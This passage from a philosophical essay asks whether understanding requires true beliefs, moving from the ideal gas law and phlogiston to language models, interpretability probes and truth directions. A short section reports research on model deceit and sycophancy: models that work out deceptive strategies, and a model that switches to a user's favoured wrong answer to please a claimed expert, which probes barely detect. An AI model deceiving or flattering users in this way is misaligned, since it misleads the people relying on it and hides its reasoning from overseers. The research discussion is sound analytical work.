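| 0.1 litres | 246 atm | about 71 atm | about 250% |

(Van der Waals's equation is an approximation too, though a much better one at high pressure.)

Suppose two technicians, Iris and Paul, use the ideal gas law every day for gases at about atmospheric pressure. Iris knows roughly where the law stops working, while Paul believes that it and its assumptions are literally true. They get the same answers at work, and nobody who tested them only near that pressure could tell them apart.

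Then someone asks why a carbon dioxide fire extinguisher has liquid in it. Iris can say that the molecules are close enough together for their attraction to hold them in a liquid. Paul can't explain it, because molecules that don't attract one another would remain a gas however tightly they were packed. Iris also understands why the law works so well at 25 litres, whereas Paul thinks it works because it is true. He could even find misleading support for this, because the size of the molecules and their attraction push the pressure in opposite directions. Under some conditions, the errors from ignoring them cancel and the ideal law gives the right pressure.

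Paul still understands something about gases. He knows that squeezing a thin gas into half the space roughly doubles its pressure, and he can use this to decide how much to put in a tank. But Iris understands truths that he doesn't, about when the law holds and why.

Doyle and colleagues point out that the most obvious falsehoods are in the law's derivation, not in the law itself, which doesn't mention molecules. To derive the law, physicists count the arrangements open to the molecules. If the molecules don't affect one another, the number of places open to each is proportional to the volume V, so the count for N molecules is proportional to Vᴺ. The pressure is kT times the rate at which the logarithm of this count grows with volume, where k is Boltzmann's constant. The logarithm of Vᴺ is N ln V, which grows at the rate N/V. So P = NkT/V, and since Nk equals nR, this is the ideal gas law.

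If the molecules do affect one another, the places open to each depend on where all the others are, and a huge sum replaces Vᴺ. According to Doyle and colleagues, the false assumption that molecules don't interact makes the derivation easier to follow and shows clearly that the forces between them don't matter to a thin gas. It can also help physicists with new problems. The particles in liquid helium do interact, but by treating it as a gas of non-interacting particles, physicists can predict that it will change into a new state at 3.3 K. It actually becomes a superfluid, a liquid that flows without friction, at 2.17 K.

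A critic might answer that physicists can derive the law from something more accurate, the virial equation:

PV/NkT = 1 + B/V + C/V² + …

The B term corrects for forces between pairs of molecules, the C term for forces among triplets, and so on. All these corrections shrink as the volume grows, which is why ignoring them works. With van der Waals's constants for carbon dioxide, B/V is about −0.004 at 25 litres and −0.10 at 1 litre, so this one term accounts for nearly all of the error in the first two rows of the table. Doyle and colleagues reply that this derivation also idealises, because it lets the volume and the number of molecules go to infinity. They add that the long derivation better explains why the forces are irrelevant, though the short one makes it clearer that they are. They judge the two roughly equal, which is all their test requires.

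But a physicist can learn both derivations, and she will then understand the law better than someone who knows only the short one, because she also knows why the short derivation's false assumption does no harm. Kareem Khalifa, who co-wrote the paper, seems to see merit in both sides. In the same year, he co-wrote a critique of people who use the gas law to argue against the truth requirement.

### Accepting without believing

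Iris uses the assumption that molecules have no size, but she doesn't believe it. Philosophers say that she *accepts* it. Believing a claim means taking it to be true, while accepting it means using it as a premise for some purpose, which can be reasonable even when one knows the claim is false. Duncan Pritchard uses this distinction to defend the truth requirement. If scientists accept their idealisations without believing them, all their beliefs about gases may be true.

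Elgin grants that scientists don't believe their idealisations, but she thinks the falsehoods they accept are still part of how they understand the world. Her opponents reply that the understanding comes from the truths that scientists extract from the idealisations. Michael Strevens, for example, thinks that a model with no forces between molecules represents the fact that those forces make no difference to the behaviour being explained. When a baseball breaks a window, the players' shouts also make the glass vibrate, but an explanation can leave the shouts out because the window would have broken without them.

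Other defenders of truth say that an idealisation is approximately true. Ross (2021) also defends truth, but in *The Truth About Better Understanding?* thinks this won't always work, because no finite population is approximately infinite. That is right about the number of animals, but biologists assume an infinite population to remove the effects of chance on which genes spread, and in a large population those effects can be close to zero. Similarly, carbon dioxide molecules in a 25-litre container do attract one another, but this changes the pressure by less than 1%. Often it is exactly true that an assumption makes little difference, even though the assumption itself is far from true.

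So idealisations support non-factivism less than they seem to. They show that scientists need to use falsehoods, and perhaps always will, but a competent scientist can state what she has learned from them without asserting anything false.

This reply doesn't work for people who believe their false theories, as the child and Copernicus did.

### De Regt's alternative

The philosopher Henk de Regt (2015), in *Scientific understanding*, treats understanding as a skill and thinks the argument is wrong to treat it as a kind of knowledge. In his view, scientists understand a phenomenon if they can use a theory to build models of it and predict what it will do. He argues that the theory has to be intelligible for this, but it doesn't have to be true.

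Unlike Riggs, de Regt defines a theory's intelligibility as the value that scientists place on the features that make it easy for them to use. Intelligibility therefore depends on the scientists, since a theory full of diagrams may suit one physicist but be useless to another. A review of his book *Understanding Scientific Understanding* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews quotes a test he proposes, by which a theory is intelligible to scientists if they can recognise its characteristic consequences without doing exact calculations. For example, someone who thinks of a gas as moving molecules can see that heating a sealed can will raise the pressure, because faster molecules hit the walls harder and more often.

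On de Regt's account, scientists understand a phenomenon when their explanation of it is based on an intelligible theory, is consistent and fits the observations. By this standard, Ptolemy arguably understood why Mars drifts backwards, at least until astronomers made better observations.

The reviewer objects that a just-so story could also pass. In Kipling's story, the elephant has a long trunk because a crocodile once pulled its nose. A storyteller can always make a tale like this consistent with itself and with what everyone already knows, but the tale doesn't help anyone understand elephants.

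De Regt and Gijsbers (2017) give a better answer to this problem in *How false theories can yield genuine understanding*. They replace the truth requirement with a requirement of *effectiveness*, as Gurova (2021) explains in *The Uses of Truth*. An effective theory tends to produce correct predictions, practical applications and fruitful ideas for research. Newton's theory of gravity is effective, although Einstein's replaced it. Astrology isn't, and neither is the theory that angels push the planets round, because angels could push a planet anywhere and so the theory doesn't predict where it will be.

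The requirement that ideas be fruitful seems too easy to meet. In 1669 the alchemist Hennig Brand boiled down large quantities of urine in the hope of making gold, and discovered phosphorus. His theory led to an important discovery, but it would be odd to say that he understood either substance. De Regt and Gijsbers could reply that a *tendency* to produce results takes more than one lucky find. A theory that produced results for decades would be a better test.

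### What phlogiston got right

Their best example is phlogiston, which the German chemist Georg Stahl made the basis of a general theory in the early eighteenth century. He held that metals, like wood, contain phlogiston and can release it. According to the theory, lead heated in air turns into a powder, then called a calx, because its phlogiston escapes. Heating the calx with charcoal, which is rich in phlogiston, restores the metal. The theory explained burning, the decay of metals, their recovery from ores, and breathing in terms of the same substance.

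Phlogiston theory also made predictions. In the early 1780s Joseph Priestley believed that "inflammable air", now called hydrogen, was phlogiston itself. If so, a calx ought to absorb it and turn into metal. Priestley heated lead calx in hydrogen with a burning lens, and the gas disappeared and lead formed.

The obvious difficulty was that a calx weighs more than the metal it came from, which is strange if the metal has only lost something. A few chemists suggested that phlogiston had negative weight, but Chang argues in *The Hidden History of Phlogiston* that most of its defenders more sensibly agreed with the French chemist Antoine Lavoisier that the metal absorbed something from the air, and held that it also lost phlogiston. Richard Kirwan tried to work this out in detail and supposed that a calx might contain "fixed air" (carbon dioxide), but nobody could get any out of a calx that was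 free of carbon impurities. He eventually gave up the theory.

Henry Cavendish did better with a theory in which oxygen was water without its phlogiston, and a calx was a metal that had lost phlogiston and gained water. Lavoisier held that a calx was metal plus oxygen. On Cavendish's view of oxygen, the two accounts give a calx the same contents, so it should weigh the same on both. Cavendish remarked that it would be "very difficult to determine by experiment" which account was truer.

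Lavoisier was right about oxygen and metals, but he also made large mistakes. He thought that all acids contained oxygen, and that the heat of a fire was a fluid called caloric, which oxygen gas released as it combined with the fuel. Chang notes that gunpowder was a problem for this theory, since it burns well without oxygen gas. In 1774 Carl Scheele produced chlorine, a yellow-green gas, from muriatic acid. He called it muriatic acid without phlogiston, while Lavoisier's followers called it *oxygenated* muriatic acid. Chlorine contains no oxygen, and muriatic acid is hydrogen chloride, so Scheele was right if one reads "hydrogen" for "phlogiston".

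If one false central belief were enough to rule out understanding a subject, nobody in 1790 understood combustion, not even Lavoisier. It seems more accurate to say that Lavoisier better understood how metals burn, and Scheele better understood chlorine. Stahl and Priestley did not understand why a log burns, because they had the wrong cause. But they did understand parts of the wider subject, including that burning and the decay of metals are the same kind of process and that charcoal can reverse the decay.

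De Regt and Gijsbers would say that chemists understood these things because phlogiston theory was effective. *Structural realism versus standard scientific realism* (2011) argues that the theory was to some extent correct about the causal or lawlike structure of the world, which may explain why it was effective. Where Priestley saw phlogiston leaving a metal, a modern chemist sees oxygen joining it, and where he saw phlogiston returning, a modern chemist sees oxygen leaving. If the theory hadn't got this pattern right, its success with the lead calx would have been a remarkable coincidence.

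### Does the understanding come only from the truths?

Ross uses this idea to defend the truth requirement in general. He holds that understanding consists entirely of true beliefs, and that false ones help only by leading people to true ones. Suppose a man from Espoo, a Finnish city next to Helsinki, tells a London bartender that he comes from Helsinki. This is false, but the bartender now correctly believes that the man is Finnish and used to cold winters. If the man had said "Espoo", the bartender might have learned nothing.

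The child who believes that humans descended from apes is like the bartender. She probably also believes that humans have non-human ancestors, have a lot in common with apes, and came about through gradual change. Ross thinks that these true beliefs are her understanding of evolution. He imagines another child who believes that humans descended from apes, but thinks it happened overnight. This second child understands less, although both have the same false belief. This explanation also works for Elgin's butterfly example. A child who thought that humans evolved from butterflies would be right that we have non-human ancestors but wrong about which animals we resemble.

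To show that the false belief adds no understanding of its own, Ross imagines two children who already have all the true beliefs. One is then told that humans descended from apes, and she believes it but learns nothing else. Ross thinks her understanding does not change.

That seems right as he describes it, but his description leaves out what the false belief normally does. "We came from apes" is easy to remember, and a child can use it to infer things nobody has told her, such as that her distant ancestors probably had hair. Ross replies that until she draws the conclusion, she has only the capacity to understand more. Anyone who agrees with de Regt that understanding *is* a capacity will reject this. So the dispute about truth partly depends on whether understanding consists of beliefs or abilities.

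Ross's account is also less strict than it sounds. He says that the beliefs on his lists are true "at least as generalisations or approximations", although he had criticised other defenders of truth for relying on approximation. And it is doubtful that early astronomers believed some of the truths he credits to them. He suggests that people who adopted an earth-centred model learned that divine will does not move many of the heavenly bodies, but Ptolemy thought that the planets were divine and moved themselves. Ross could replace this example with another truth, such as that the planets follow regular paths.

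His treatment of idealisations is more convincing. Crows on Mandarte Island in British Columbia open whelks, a kind of shellfish, by dropping them on rocks from about five metres. The biologist Zach built a model to explain why they use that height. It weighs the energy in a whelk against the energy spent flying up to drop it, and it treats all flight as if it were horizontal. A reader who doesn't notice this simplification can still learn that five metres is a good compromise between breaking the shell and saving energy. John Greco has suggested that a scientist who mistakes an idealised model for the literal truth understands only the model. That seems too severe here, as it was for Paul.

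### Useful falsehoods and merely coherent ones

The owner of the burnt house also had a false account connected to many true beliefs. It was as coherent as Stahl's theory, but it didn't help him understand the fire.

One difference is that nothing in the owner's story corresponds to what happened. A chemist can translate much of what Priestley wrote about phlogiston into claims about oxygen or hydrogen, and many of those claims come out true. The owner's claims about an arsonist can't be translated into true claims about faulty wiring in this way. If he acts on his story, he will install a security camera and rebuild the house with the same kind of cable.

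Success in use is evidence of this kind of correspondence, though some successes are better evidence than others. The arson story fits the letter and the window because the owner made it up to fit them. Priestley's experiment was a harder test, since nobody had devised phlogiston theory to explain what lead calx does in hydrogen. Even a long run of correct predictions may be misleading if they are all of one kind. This was true of Ptolemy's predictions, and it is true of those made by some AI systems that predict well with false laws.

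Knowing a falsehood's limits is different, because that knowledge is the person's and not part of the theory. The child and Copernicus didn't know where their beliefs would fail, and they still understood more than before. But someone who doesn't know the limits can't tell when to stop relying on the falsehood. Paul would calculate the pressure in a 0.1-litre cylinder as confidently as in a 25-litre one, and his answer would be more than three times too high.

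Chemists in 1784 couldn't have checked phlogiston theory by translating it into modern chemistry, which didn't exist yet. They could only test whether it worked on something new.

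## Can a language model have the states that understanding requires?

Stahl believed in phlogiston and Ptolemy believed that the earth stood still, so philosophers can ask whether those beliefs had to be true for either man to understand anything. It is less clear what the question would apply to in a language model. A model produces some false sentences, but so can a printing press, which isn't mistaken about anything. The truth requirement applies to a model only if something in it can be right or wrong about the world, as a belief can.

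Whether a model needs beliefs to understand something depends on what understanding is. Chen and colleagues sort the possible accounts into two families. Model-based accounts identify understanding with something inside the system, such as an accurate representation of the target, while ability-based accounts identify it with what the system can do, such as answer new questions about the target. Either kind of account can also require that the system acquired its representations or abilities through the right causal contact with the target. It can require subjective experience as well.

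### Two programs that predict falling objects

Chen and colleagues compare these accounts using two imaginary programs that predict how far an object will fall in a given time. LOOK-UP finds the answer in a table of past measurements. EQUATION uses the formula d = ½gt², where t is the time and g is the acceleration due to gravity. The formula ignores air resistance. In one test, LOOK-UP gets 83% of the answers right and EQUATION gets 76%.

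Suppose the objects are tennis balls. EQUATION predicts that a ball will fall 44 metres in three seconds, but air resistance slows a real ball, so it falls only about 35 metres. LOOK-UP gives the right figure because somebody once measured it.

A scientist who equates understanding with good test scores will conclude that LOOK-UP understands falling objects better than EQUATION does. A scientist who holds a model-based account will conclude the opposite, because EQUATION represents how distance depends on time. In twice the time, an object falls four times as far. The numbers in LOOK-UP's table roughly follow this pattern, but nothing in the program represents it.

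An ability-based account can also favour EQUATION if the test includes new cases. EQUATION can answer for 2.5 seconds, but LOOK-UP can't if it has entries only for whole seconds. EQUATION's answer of 31 metres is right for an object that the air hardly slows, but about five metres too far for a tennis ball. For 15 seconds, EQUATION would answer 1,100 metres, but the ball would have fallen only about 300. EQUATION is like Paul, the technician who took the ideal gas law to be literally true, in that it has the central dependence right but doesn't include the limits within which the formula works.

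Causal history gives a less clear result. Somebody timed real objects to fill in LOOK-UP's table, but the example doesn't specify where EQUATION's formula came from. LOOK-UP may therefore have some claim to understand something narrow, such as how those objects fell on those occasions. Chen and colleagues illustrate the requirement with an AI therapist that has learned about a patient called Alex. Another patient, Alex B., is so similar that talking to her would have left the therapist in the same internal state. If the therapist understands Alex but not Alex B., the difference can only be in its history. Kelp relied on the same idea in the case of the sect's founder who arrived at a true theory by luck.

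Requiring experience for understanding doesn't distinguish the two programs, since presumably neither feels anything. The requirement is more plausible for understanding something like love. A mother who tells her 13-year-old daughter "You don't know what love is" means that her daughter hasn't felt it. It is harder to see what experience would add to an understanding of tennis balls.

### Searle's room and Block's table

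In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese, locked in a room with a book of instructions. People outside pass him messages in Chinese. He follows the book to work out which symbols to pass back, and the people outside think they are talking to a Chinese speaker. Searle concluded that a computer can't understand a language just by following rules for manipulating symbols.

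The usual reply is that the man is only one part of the system, and that the man and the book together might understand Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the book and still not understand a word. But this answer relies on asking the man, and his ignorance shows only that carrying out the rules doesn't make *him* understand. That leaves open whether the system understands, since a Chinese speaker understands Chinese even though no single neuron in their brain does.

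Ned Block's example is a harder case for ability-based accounts. He imagined a machine with a table of sensible replies for every conversation a tester could have with it in a limited time. This is LOOK-UP on an enormous scale, and new questions can't expose it because the table already covers them all. Someone who holds an ability-based account must either accept that the machine understands or admit that what happens inside it matters too.

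But no real language model could be Block's machine. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ possible prompts of only 20 tokens. Even if just one in a trillion made sense, they would outnumber the atoms in the observable universe. A model therefore has to answer most prompts without a stored reply. It might still do this shallowly, using rules of thumb about which words tend to follow which.

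### What researchers have found inside models

Beckmann and Queloz (2025) argue in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* that models do more than this. Their evidence comes from interpretability research, in which scientists inspect and alter a network's internal workings to find out what it computes. They distinguish three tiers of understanding.

The lowest tier is conceptual understanding, which a model has when it connects different descriptions of the same thing. As a model processes text, it turns each token into a long list of numbers, called activations. Researchers picture this list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and have found that some directions in the space correspond to recognisable things. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic found a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge in the model Claude 3 Sonnet. It was active for the bridge's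 name in many languages, for photographs of the bridge, and for phrases such as "the colored bridge in SF", and its strongest activity occurred only when the bridge was involved. When the researchers raised this activity to ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge.

Beckmann and Queloz think that a direction like this can be wrong. Training selected it because tracking the bridge improved the model's predictions, so that is its function. If it responds strongly to a ferry, it misrepresents the ferry. If they are right, at least one part of the model can be mistaken in a way that a printing press can't.

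The middle tier is understanding the state of the world, and their main example is a small model called Othello-GPT. Othello is a board game in which players trap and flip each other's discs, so one move can change the colour of many squares. Researchers trained the model on lists of moves without showing it the board or the rules. It learned to produce legal moves, even in games that began with an opening they had left out of its training. They then trained a probe, a simple program for reading a particular piece of information from a network's activations. The probe identified almost perfectly which squares were empty and which player held the others. When the researchers altered the network's internal record of a disc, the network switched to moves that were legal only on the altered board, which shows that it used the record to choose its moves.

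At the top is principled understanding, which replaces many separate facts with the rule behind them. Another small network learned to add numbers on a clock with 113 hours, where 55 + 71 makes 13 (126 minus 113). At first it memorised its training examples and failed on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through the examples, it began to get nearly all the new sums right too. Neel Nanda and his colleagues found that it was turning each number into an angle, so that 55 became 55/113 of a full turn. It added the angles for the two numbers, a and b, and in effect gave each possible answer c the score

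cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

where k is how many times faster than the basic clock the circle turns. The right answer, 13, always scores 1. When k is 1, the wrong answer 12 scores 0.998, which is too close for comfort. When k is 40, 12 scores only −0.61, but 30 scores 0.99. The network added up the scores for five values of k, and only the right answer did well on all of them.

This network started out like LOOK-UP and became like EQUATION, except that its law was exactly true. This is good evidence that training a network to predict the next token can produce more than a store of phrases. But the clock and the Othello board are tiny, closed systems. Othello-GPT also seems to stop relying on its representation of the board near the end of a game, when shortcuts work just as well. Beckmann and Queloz accept that large models use shallow shortcuts alongside better mechanisms. So finding a good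 mechanism for addition in a model is no evidence about how the same model produces an explanation of fire.

### Could the words mean nothing?

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that a model's outputs have no literal meaning. If they are right, a model never gives explanations, true or false.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye begin with a woman called Sita, who sees something stuck in a window, thinks it is a flying mammal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment. Most people would still judge that Sita said something false, so her intention must help to determine what "bat" meant. Hattiangadi and Schoubye extend this to all words, because any string of sounds could mean anything under some convention, and a speaker has to adopt one. People's intentions are usually implicit,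 but they think that models lack even implicit intentions, since engineers train them only to predict tokens. They add that a model encodes "bat" in the same way whether the word refers to an animal or to sports equipment.

That last point is true only of the first step. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, use the same word to explain the next step. If "baseball" has already appeared, the model's encoding of "bat" may lose its animal-related features as the model brings in information from earlier in the text. Hattiangadi and Schoubye describe an implicit intention as a connection from an internal representation to what the speaker does. The Golden Gate direction looks quite like a representation with such a connection.

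They have a better argument. Suppose a community wrote exactly the same sentences as English speakers but meant very different things by them. A model trained on its writing would be identical to one trained on ours, so nothing in the model could depend on what the words meant. This is a serious problem for a model that learns only from text, but less so for one that also learns from pictures. If the community used "bridge" to mean a banana, the word would appear beside photographs of bananas, and the model would learn something different.

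Other philosophers think that a model's words can get their meanings from human use. For example, suppose Lucy first hears of the mathematician Peano from an unreliable website, which credits him with Gödel's proof that arithmetic is incomplete. When she repeats this, she says something false about Peano, although she knows nothing else about him. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argue that a model can refer to Peano in the same way, by picking up the name from people who use it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer, following Saul Kripke, that Lucy refers to Peano only if she intends to use the name as others do. Somebody who hears "Napoleon" and decides to give the name to a pet aardvark isn't talking about the emperor. But this example shows only that a new intention can break the link with the emperor, not that an intention is needed to keep it.

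Even if Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right, false outputs will still mislead people. They accept that readers give a model's words an "ersatz" meaning by pretending that a competent speaker produced them, much as someone might read a sentence in a trail left by an ant. A reader could come to believe falsely in this way that wood gives off phlogiston. But the false sentence would no more be evidence that the model had misunderstood wood than the same sentence in an ant's trail would be evidence that the ant had.

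### Does anything in a model track truth?

In *Language Without Propositions*, Mácha (2026) accepts that models represent the meanings of words but denies that they adequately represent propositions, the complete claims that can be true or false. He calls this the truth representation problem and distinguishes it from the problem of falsehoods in training data, since even a model trained only on truths could recombine familiar words into a false sentence. On his view, a model's text is coherent because its words fit together, but nothing checks whether its claims do. He therefore thinks a model that invents a fact produces text without regard to the truth, rather than making a mistake about the world.

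Part of Mácha's evidence comes from attempts to correct models. When researchers edited a model to give Windhoek as the capital of Namibia, it became less likely to give Moscow as the capital of Russia. Mácha concludes that models need a separate vector for each basic proposition. The experiment shows that the model's facts are entangled, but he accepts that today's models represent propositions across many vectors, and human memories are presumably spread over many neurons too.

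Mácha also draws on Donald Davidson's view that we can interpret someone as having beliefs only if most of those beliefs are true and they fit together. He thinks models produce too many falsehoods to qualify. But a model that got one capital in ten wrong would be making far fewer errors than Davidson thought would rule out belief.

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested whether treating a model as having beliefs helps to predict what it will do. They gave a range of models 500 cases in each of three areas: patients who might have kidney disease, games in which players try to identify a secret werewolf, and social science experiments whose results the model had to predict. For each case they asked for 16 outputs, including probabilities, decisions and bets. If a model puts the chance that a patient has kidney disease at 40%, it should recommend a test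 when told to test anyone above 33%. It should also recommend one when told that missing a case is twice as bad as testing a healthy person, because that implies the same threshold.

Smolin and Wilder used some of a model's answers to estimate a single degree of belief, z, between 0 and 1, and then used z to predict the rest. For yes-or-no decisions, they assumed that

ln(p/(1 − p)) = a + b ln(z/(1 − z))

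where p is the chance of a yes, and a and b are constants for each question. When b is positive, a yes becomes more likely as z rises, and the larger b is, the more sharply the model switches from no to yes. For the most capable models, this one number put the held-out answers in the right order about 80% to 95% of the time. Weaker models were much less predictable.

This is better evidence about belief than a count of hallucinations, and it suggests that capable models do take some things to be true. It doesn't show that those beliefs are correct, since a model could be consistently wrong about a patient. The estimated beliefs also changed as a model reasoned, so a model may sometimes hold a belief only within one conversation.

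Other researchers have looked for truth inside the network by recording a model's activations as it reads true and false statements, then training a probe to find a direction that separates the two. Collin Burns and his colleagues found such a direction without telling the probe which statements were true, by using the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) shows how predicting text could produce one. They trained a very small model on data in which true statements tended to appear with other true ones, and false with false, so telling them apart helped the model predict what came next. The model memorised individual facts first and learned to separate true from false later. So training on tokens doesn't by itself limit a model to learning facts about tokens.

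Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, trained probes on five kinds of truth in the model Llama 3.3 70B: definitions, empirical facts, logic, ethics and fiction. A probe trained on any one of these worked well on the others. But a probe that classifies "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" as true can't be tracking only what happens in the real world. It may be tracking what is correct according to the relevant source, which is the kind of truth Mark knew about Westeros.

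Ying and colleagues also pushed the model's activations along these directions. Directions specific to one subject made it more confident in correct answers, but the general direction made it slightly worse. The model may therefore contain a general marker of truth that it doesn't use. This matters because, as Chen and colleagues point out, we would hesitate to say that someone who kept misapplying Newton's law of gravitation understood it, even if a scan found the law encoded in their brain.

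The results are also fragile. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) cites earlier findings that probes trained on affirmative statements fail on negated ones. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports that truth probes generalise well, but *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) found that superficial changes in how a statement is presented degraded them. Researchers also disagree about whether a model's internal states contain better answers than its outputs. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) describes cases where the evidence in a prompt contradicts common sense, and the model's internal state matches the evidence but its yes-or-no answer does not. The title of an October 2026 paper, *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?*, continues with the answer "Mostly Not".

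*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports the most worrying result for explanations. It found that truth directions were reliable mainly when a model only had to recall a fact, and failed when it had to work out intermediate results. Explaining why a fire extinguisher contains liquid is much more like working something out than like recalling a capital city.

### Understanding without belief

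A model might not need beliefs to understand. In *Understanding without Justification or Belief*, Dellsén imagines a physicist called Carrie who lives in a world where string theory is true. She can use the theory to explain fundamental physics as well as anyone, but she doubts its methods and doesn't believe it. Dellsén thinks she plainly understands the structure of her world. She accepts the theory, as Iris accepted the assumption that molecules have no size, and Dellsén thinks acceptance is enough.

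Dellsén borrows L. Jonathan Cohen's definition of belief, on which believing a claim means being disposed to *feel* that it is true. A model without feelings would then have no beliefs, but it might still accept claims. Cohen describes acceptance as adopting a policy. It is unclear whether a model does that, though it can certainly use a claim as a premise throughout a calculation.

Dellsén also argues that understanding doesn't require justification. Alice, who has failed every assignment this year, works out a proof of Pythagoras's theorem on her own. Her record gives her good reason to think she has made a mistake, but the proof is correct and she understands the theorem. Bernie, a retired mechanic, correctly diagnoses a broken timing belt from a description given by a man he knows to be a swindler. Bernie's case is less convincing, since he might understand only what would be wrong with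 the car if the man were telling the truth. If Dellsén is right about Alice, a model with a poor record in geometry may still understand a theorem it has just proved, though its record gives us reason to be suspicious.

None of this shows that a false explanation can provide understanding. Carrie's theory is true in her world, Alice's proof is correct, and Dellsén still requires a person to grasp something approximately true in order to understand.

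### Error, confabulation, fiction and deceit

Suppose a model outputs the sentence "A log burns because it gives off phlogiston." The sentence is false, but what we can infer from it about the model depends on why the model produced it.

A model's false explanation may be an error. A model trained only on chemistry books from before 1780 might represent phlogiston as the cause of burning and use that to answer other questions, such as why charcoal turns a calx back into metal. It would then be much like the phlogiston theorist Georg Stahl, who was wrong about why wood burns but right about parts of the wider subject.

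Or the model may be confabulating, which means it has no access to the real cause and produces something that sounds like chemistry, with no intention to mislead. If the user asked again, it might give a different cause. Mácha compares this to what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called bullshit, talk by someone who doesn't care whether it is true. But Mácha adds that a human bullshitter understands the standard of truth he is ignoring, and doubts that a model does. A confabulated explanation is poor evidence that the model understands fire, even if the explanation is coherent.

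If the user had asked the model to play Stahl, the sentence would be fiction, though it would state his theory correctly. It would be no better evidence of how well the model understands combustion than an actor's lines are of how well the actor understands it.

The remaining possibility is deceit, where the model represents oxygen as the cause and outputs "phlogiston" so that the user will believe it. Keller and Eisenmann point out that a system must grasp that others can hold false beliefs to deceive someone on purpose. They cite experiments by Thilo Hagendorff in which GPT-4 and some other large models could work out deceptive strategies, such as how to mislead a burglar who asks where to find something valuable.

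A liar's false explanation can be weak evidence that he understands, rather than evidence that he doesn't. Suppose that the house fire had four possible causes: wiring, arson, a candle and lightning. The actual cause was the wiring. An owner who knows this and wants to mislead his insurer will never name the wiring, so his explanation will always be false. An owner who wants to mislead her but wrongly believes that it was arson will name one of the other three causes. If he picks at random, he will name the wiring by accident one time in three, and his explanation will be false the rest of the time. If the insurer initially thinks that the two kinds of owner are equally likely, a false explanation should raise her estimate that the owner knows the cause from 50% to 60%. If she knew that he was honest, the same explanation would prove that he didn't know.

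This reasoning could excuse any wrong answer, so an evaluator who suspects deceit needs some other reason to think the system knows better. Ying and colleagues looked for one by asking a model science and mathematics questions twice. The second time, they added a biography in which the user claimed expertise, such as a doctorate in mathematics from Berkeley, and favoured a particular answer. When the model switched to the user's answer, they counted the switch as a lie told to please the user. Probes trained on ordinary truths scored only about 0.55 at detecting these cases, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The model may have been lying in a way that those probes couldn't detect, but some of its switches may have been more like a person sincerely changing her mind after meeting an expert.

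## Can a system succeed at a task while explaining it falsely?

For centuries, Europeans blamed malaria on bad air from marshes, which is how the disease got its name (*mala aria* in Italian). Draining the marshes reduced malaria because mosquitoes breed in still water, so the method worked even though the explanation was false.

Language models can end up in the same position when they do engineering work. In *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, Chacón Sartori (2026) had a model tune software over repeated rounds and state a cause each time. He then compared how often its changes worked with how often its explanations were right.

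### Tuning programs and training a network

He ran the experiments in December 2025 and January 2026 on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, then one of the newest models, and used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 as a check. In each round, the model received some measurements, named a likely cause of the problem, chose a change from a fixed list and received the result.

One task was to speed up ten small test programs by changing how a compiler translated them into instructions for the processor. The model could choose among 12 changes, such as vectorising a loop, which makes the processor handle several numbers at once. It had only three rough measurements of the processor's activity, including the cache miss rate, which is how often the processor looked for data in its fastest memory and didn't find it.

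The other task was to improve the training of a small network that recognises objects in photographs. Here the model could choose from 24 changes, such as altering how far each training step moves the network's weights. It could see the network's errors directly, as well as the gradients that training uses to correct the weights.

*Action success* is the share of rounds in which the change improved the result. *Explanation success*, which Chacón Sartori calls abductive success, is the share in which the measurements matched the stated cause. If the model claims that smaller steps will make training more stable, and training does become more stable, he counts the explanation as right and calls it grounded.

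| Task | Action success | Explanation success |
|---|---|---|
| Compiler settings | 72% | 41% |
| Network training | 60% | 90% |

The model's changes to the compiler settings worked more often than its explanations were right, and the reverse was true in network training. These averages give only a minimum for how often one was right and the other wrong in the same round. If both measures cover the same rounds, a change worked despite a wrong explanation in at least 31% of the compiler rounds, and a change failed despite a right explanation in at least 30% of the training rounds.

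His main example from the compiler task is jacobi-2d, a program that repeatedly replaces each number in a grid with an average of itself and its neighbours. The model proposed vectorising the loop to reduce cache misses. Over ten rounds the program got faster, but the cache miss rate stayed between 22.17% and 22.18%, so the speedup must have had another cause. Chacón Sartori suggests that the processor may have been fetching data earlier or carrying out more instructions at the same time.

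In the training task, the model switched to a different method of adjusting the network's weights, and the gradients became very large. It correctly identified the switch as the cause. It then tried to fix this by capping the size of the gradients, and the network's error on test images rose from 0.77 to 1.17.

### Prior knowledge and observability

Chacón Sartori thinks that the difference between the tasks depends on how much the measurements reveal about the causes. He defines an "observability gap":

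Gap = 1 − I(O; C)/H(C)

H(C) is the uncertainty about the causes C before any observation, and I(O; C) is how much of that uncertainty the observations O remove. Suppose a program could be slow for any of four equally likely reasons, so H(C) is two bits. A measurement that always rules out two of the reasons removes one bit. Half the uncertainty remains, so the gap is 0.5. If the measurement identified the reason every time, the gap would be zero.

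In the compiler task, he argues, the gap is large, so the model falls back on what it learned from decades of writing about compilers. This includes good advice, such as vectorising simple loops, and the usual reasons for it. The advice often works even when the usual reason doesn't apply. In the training task, the measurements show the problem, so the model diagnoses it correctly. But they don't show which of 24 changes will fix it, and written advice about training networks is less reliable.

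This is plausible, and it predicts that tasks with moderately informative measurements, such as speeding up database searches, should fall between the two. But Chacón Sartori never calculates the gap for either task, and the tasks differ in many other ways, including the number of possible changes. He replies that if training were simply harder, both scores would be lower, whereas explanation success was higher. That rules out a difficulty that affects both scores equally, but training problems could still be easy to diagnose and hard to fix for reasons unrelated to observability. He accepts that he has found a pattern and not its cause, and he suggests adding noise to the training measurements to see whether explanations get worse.

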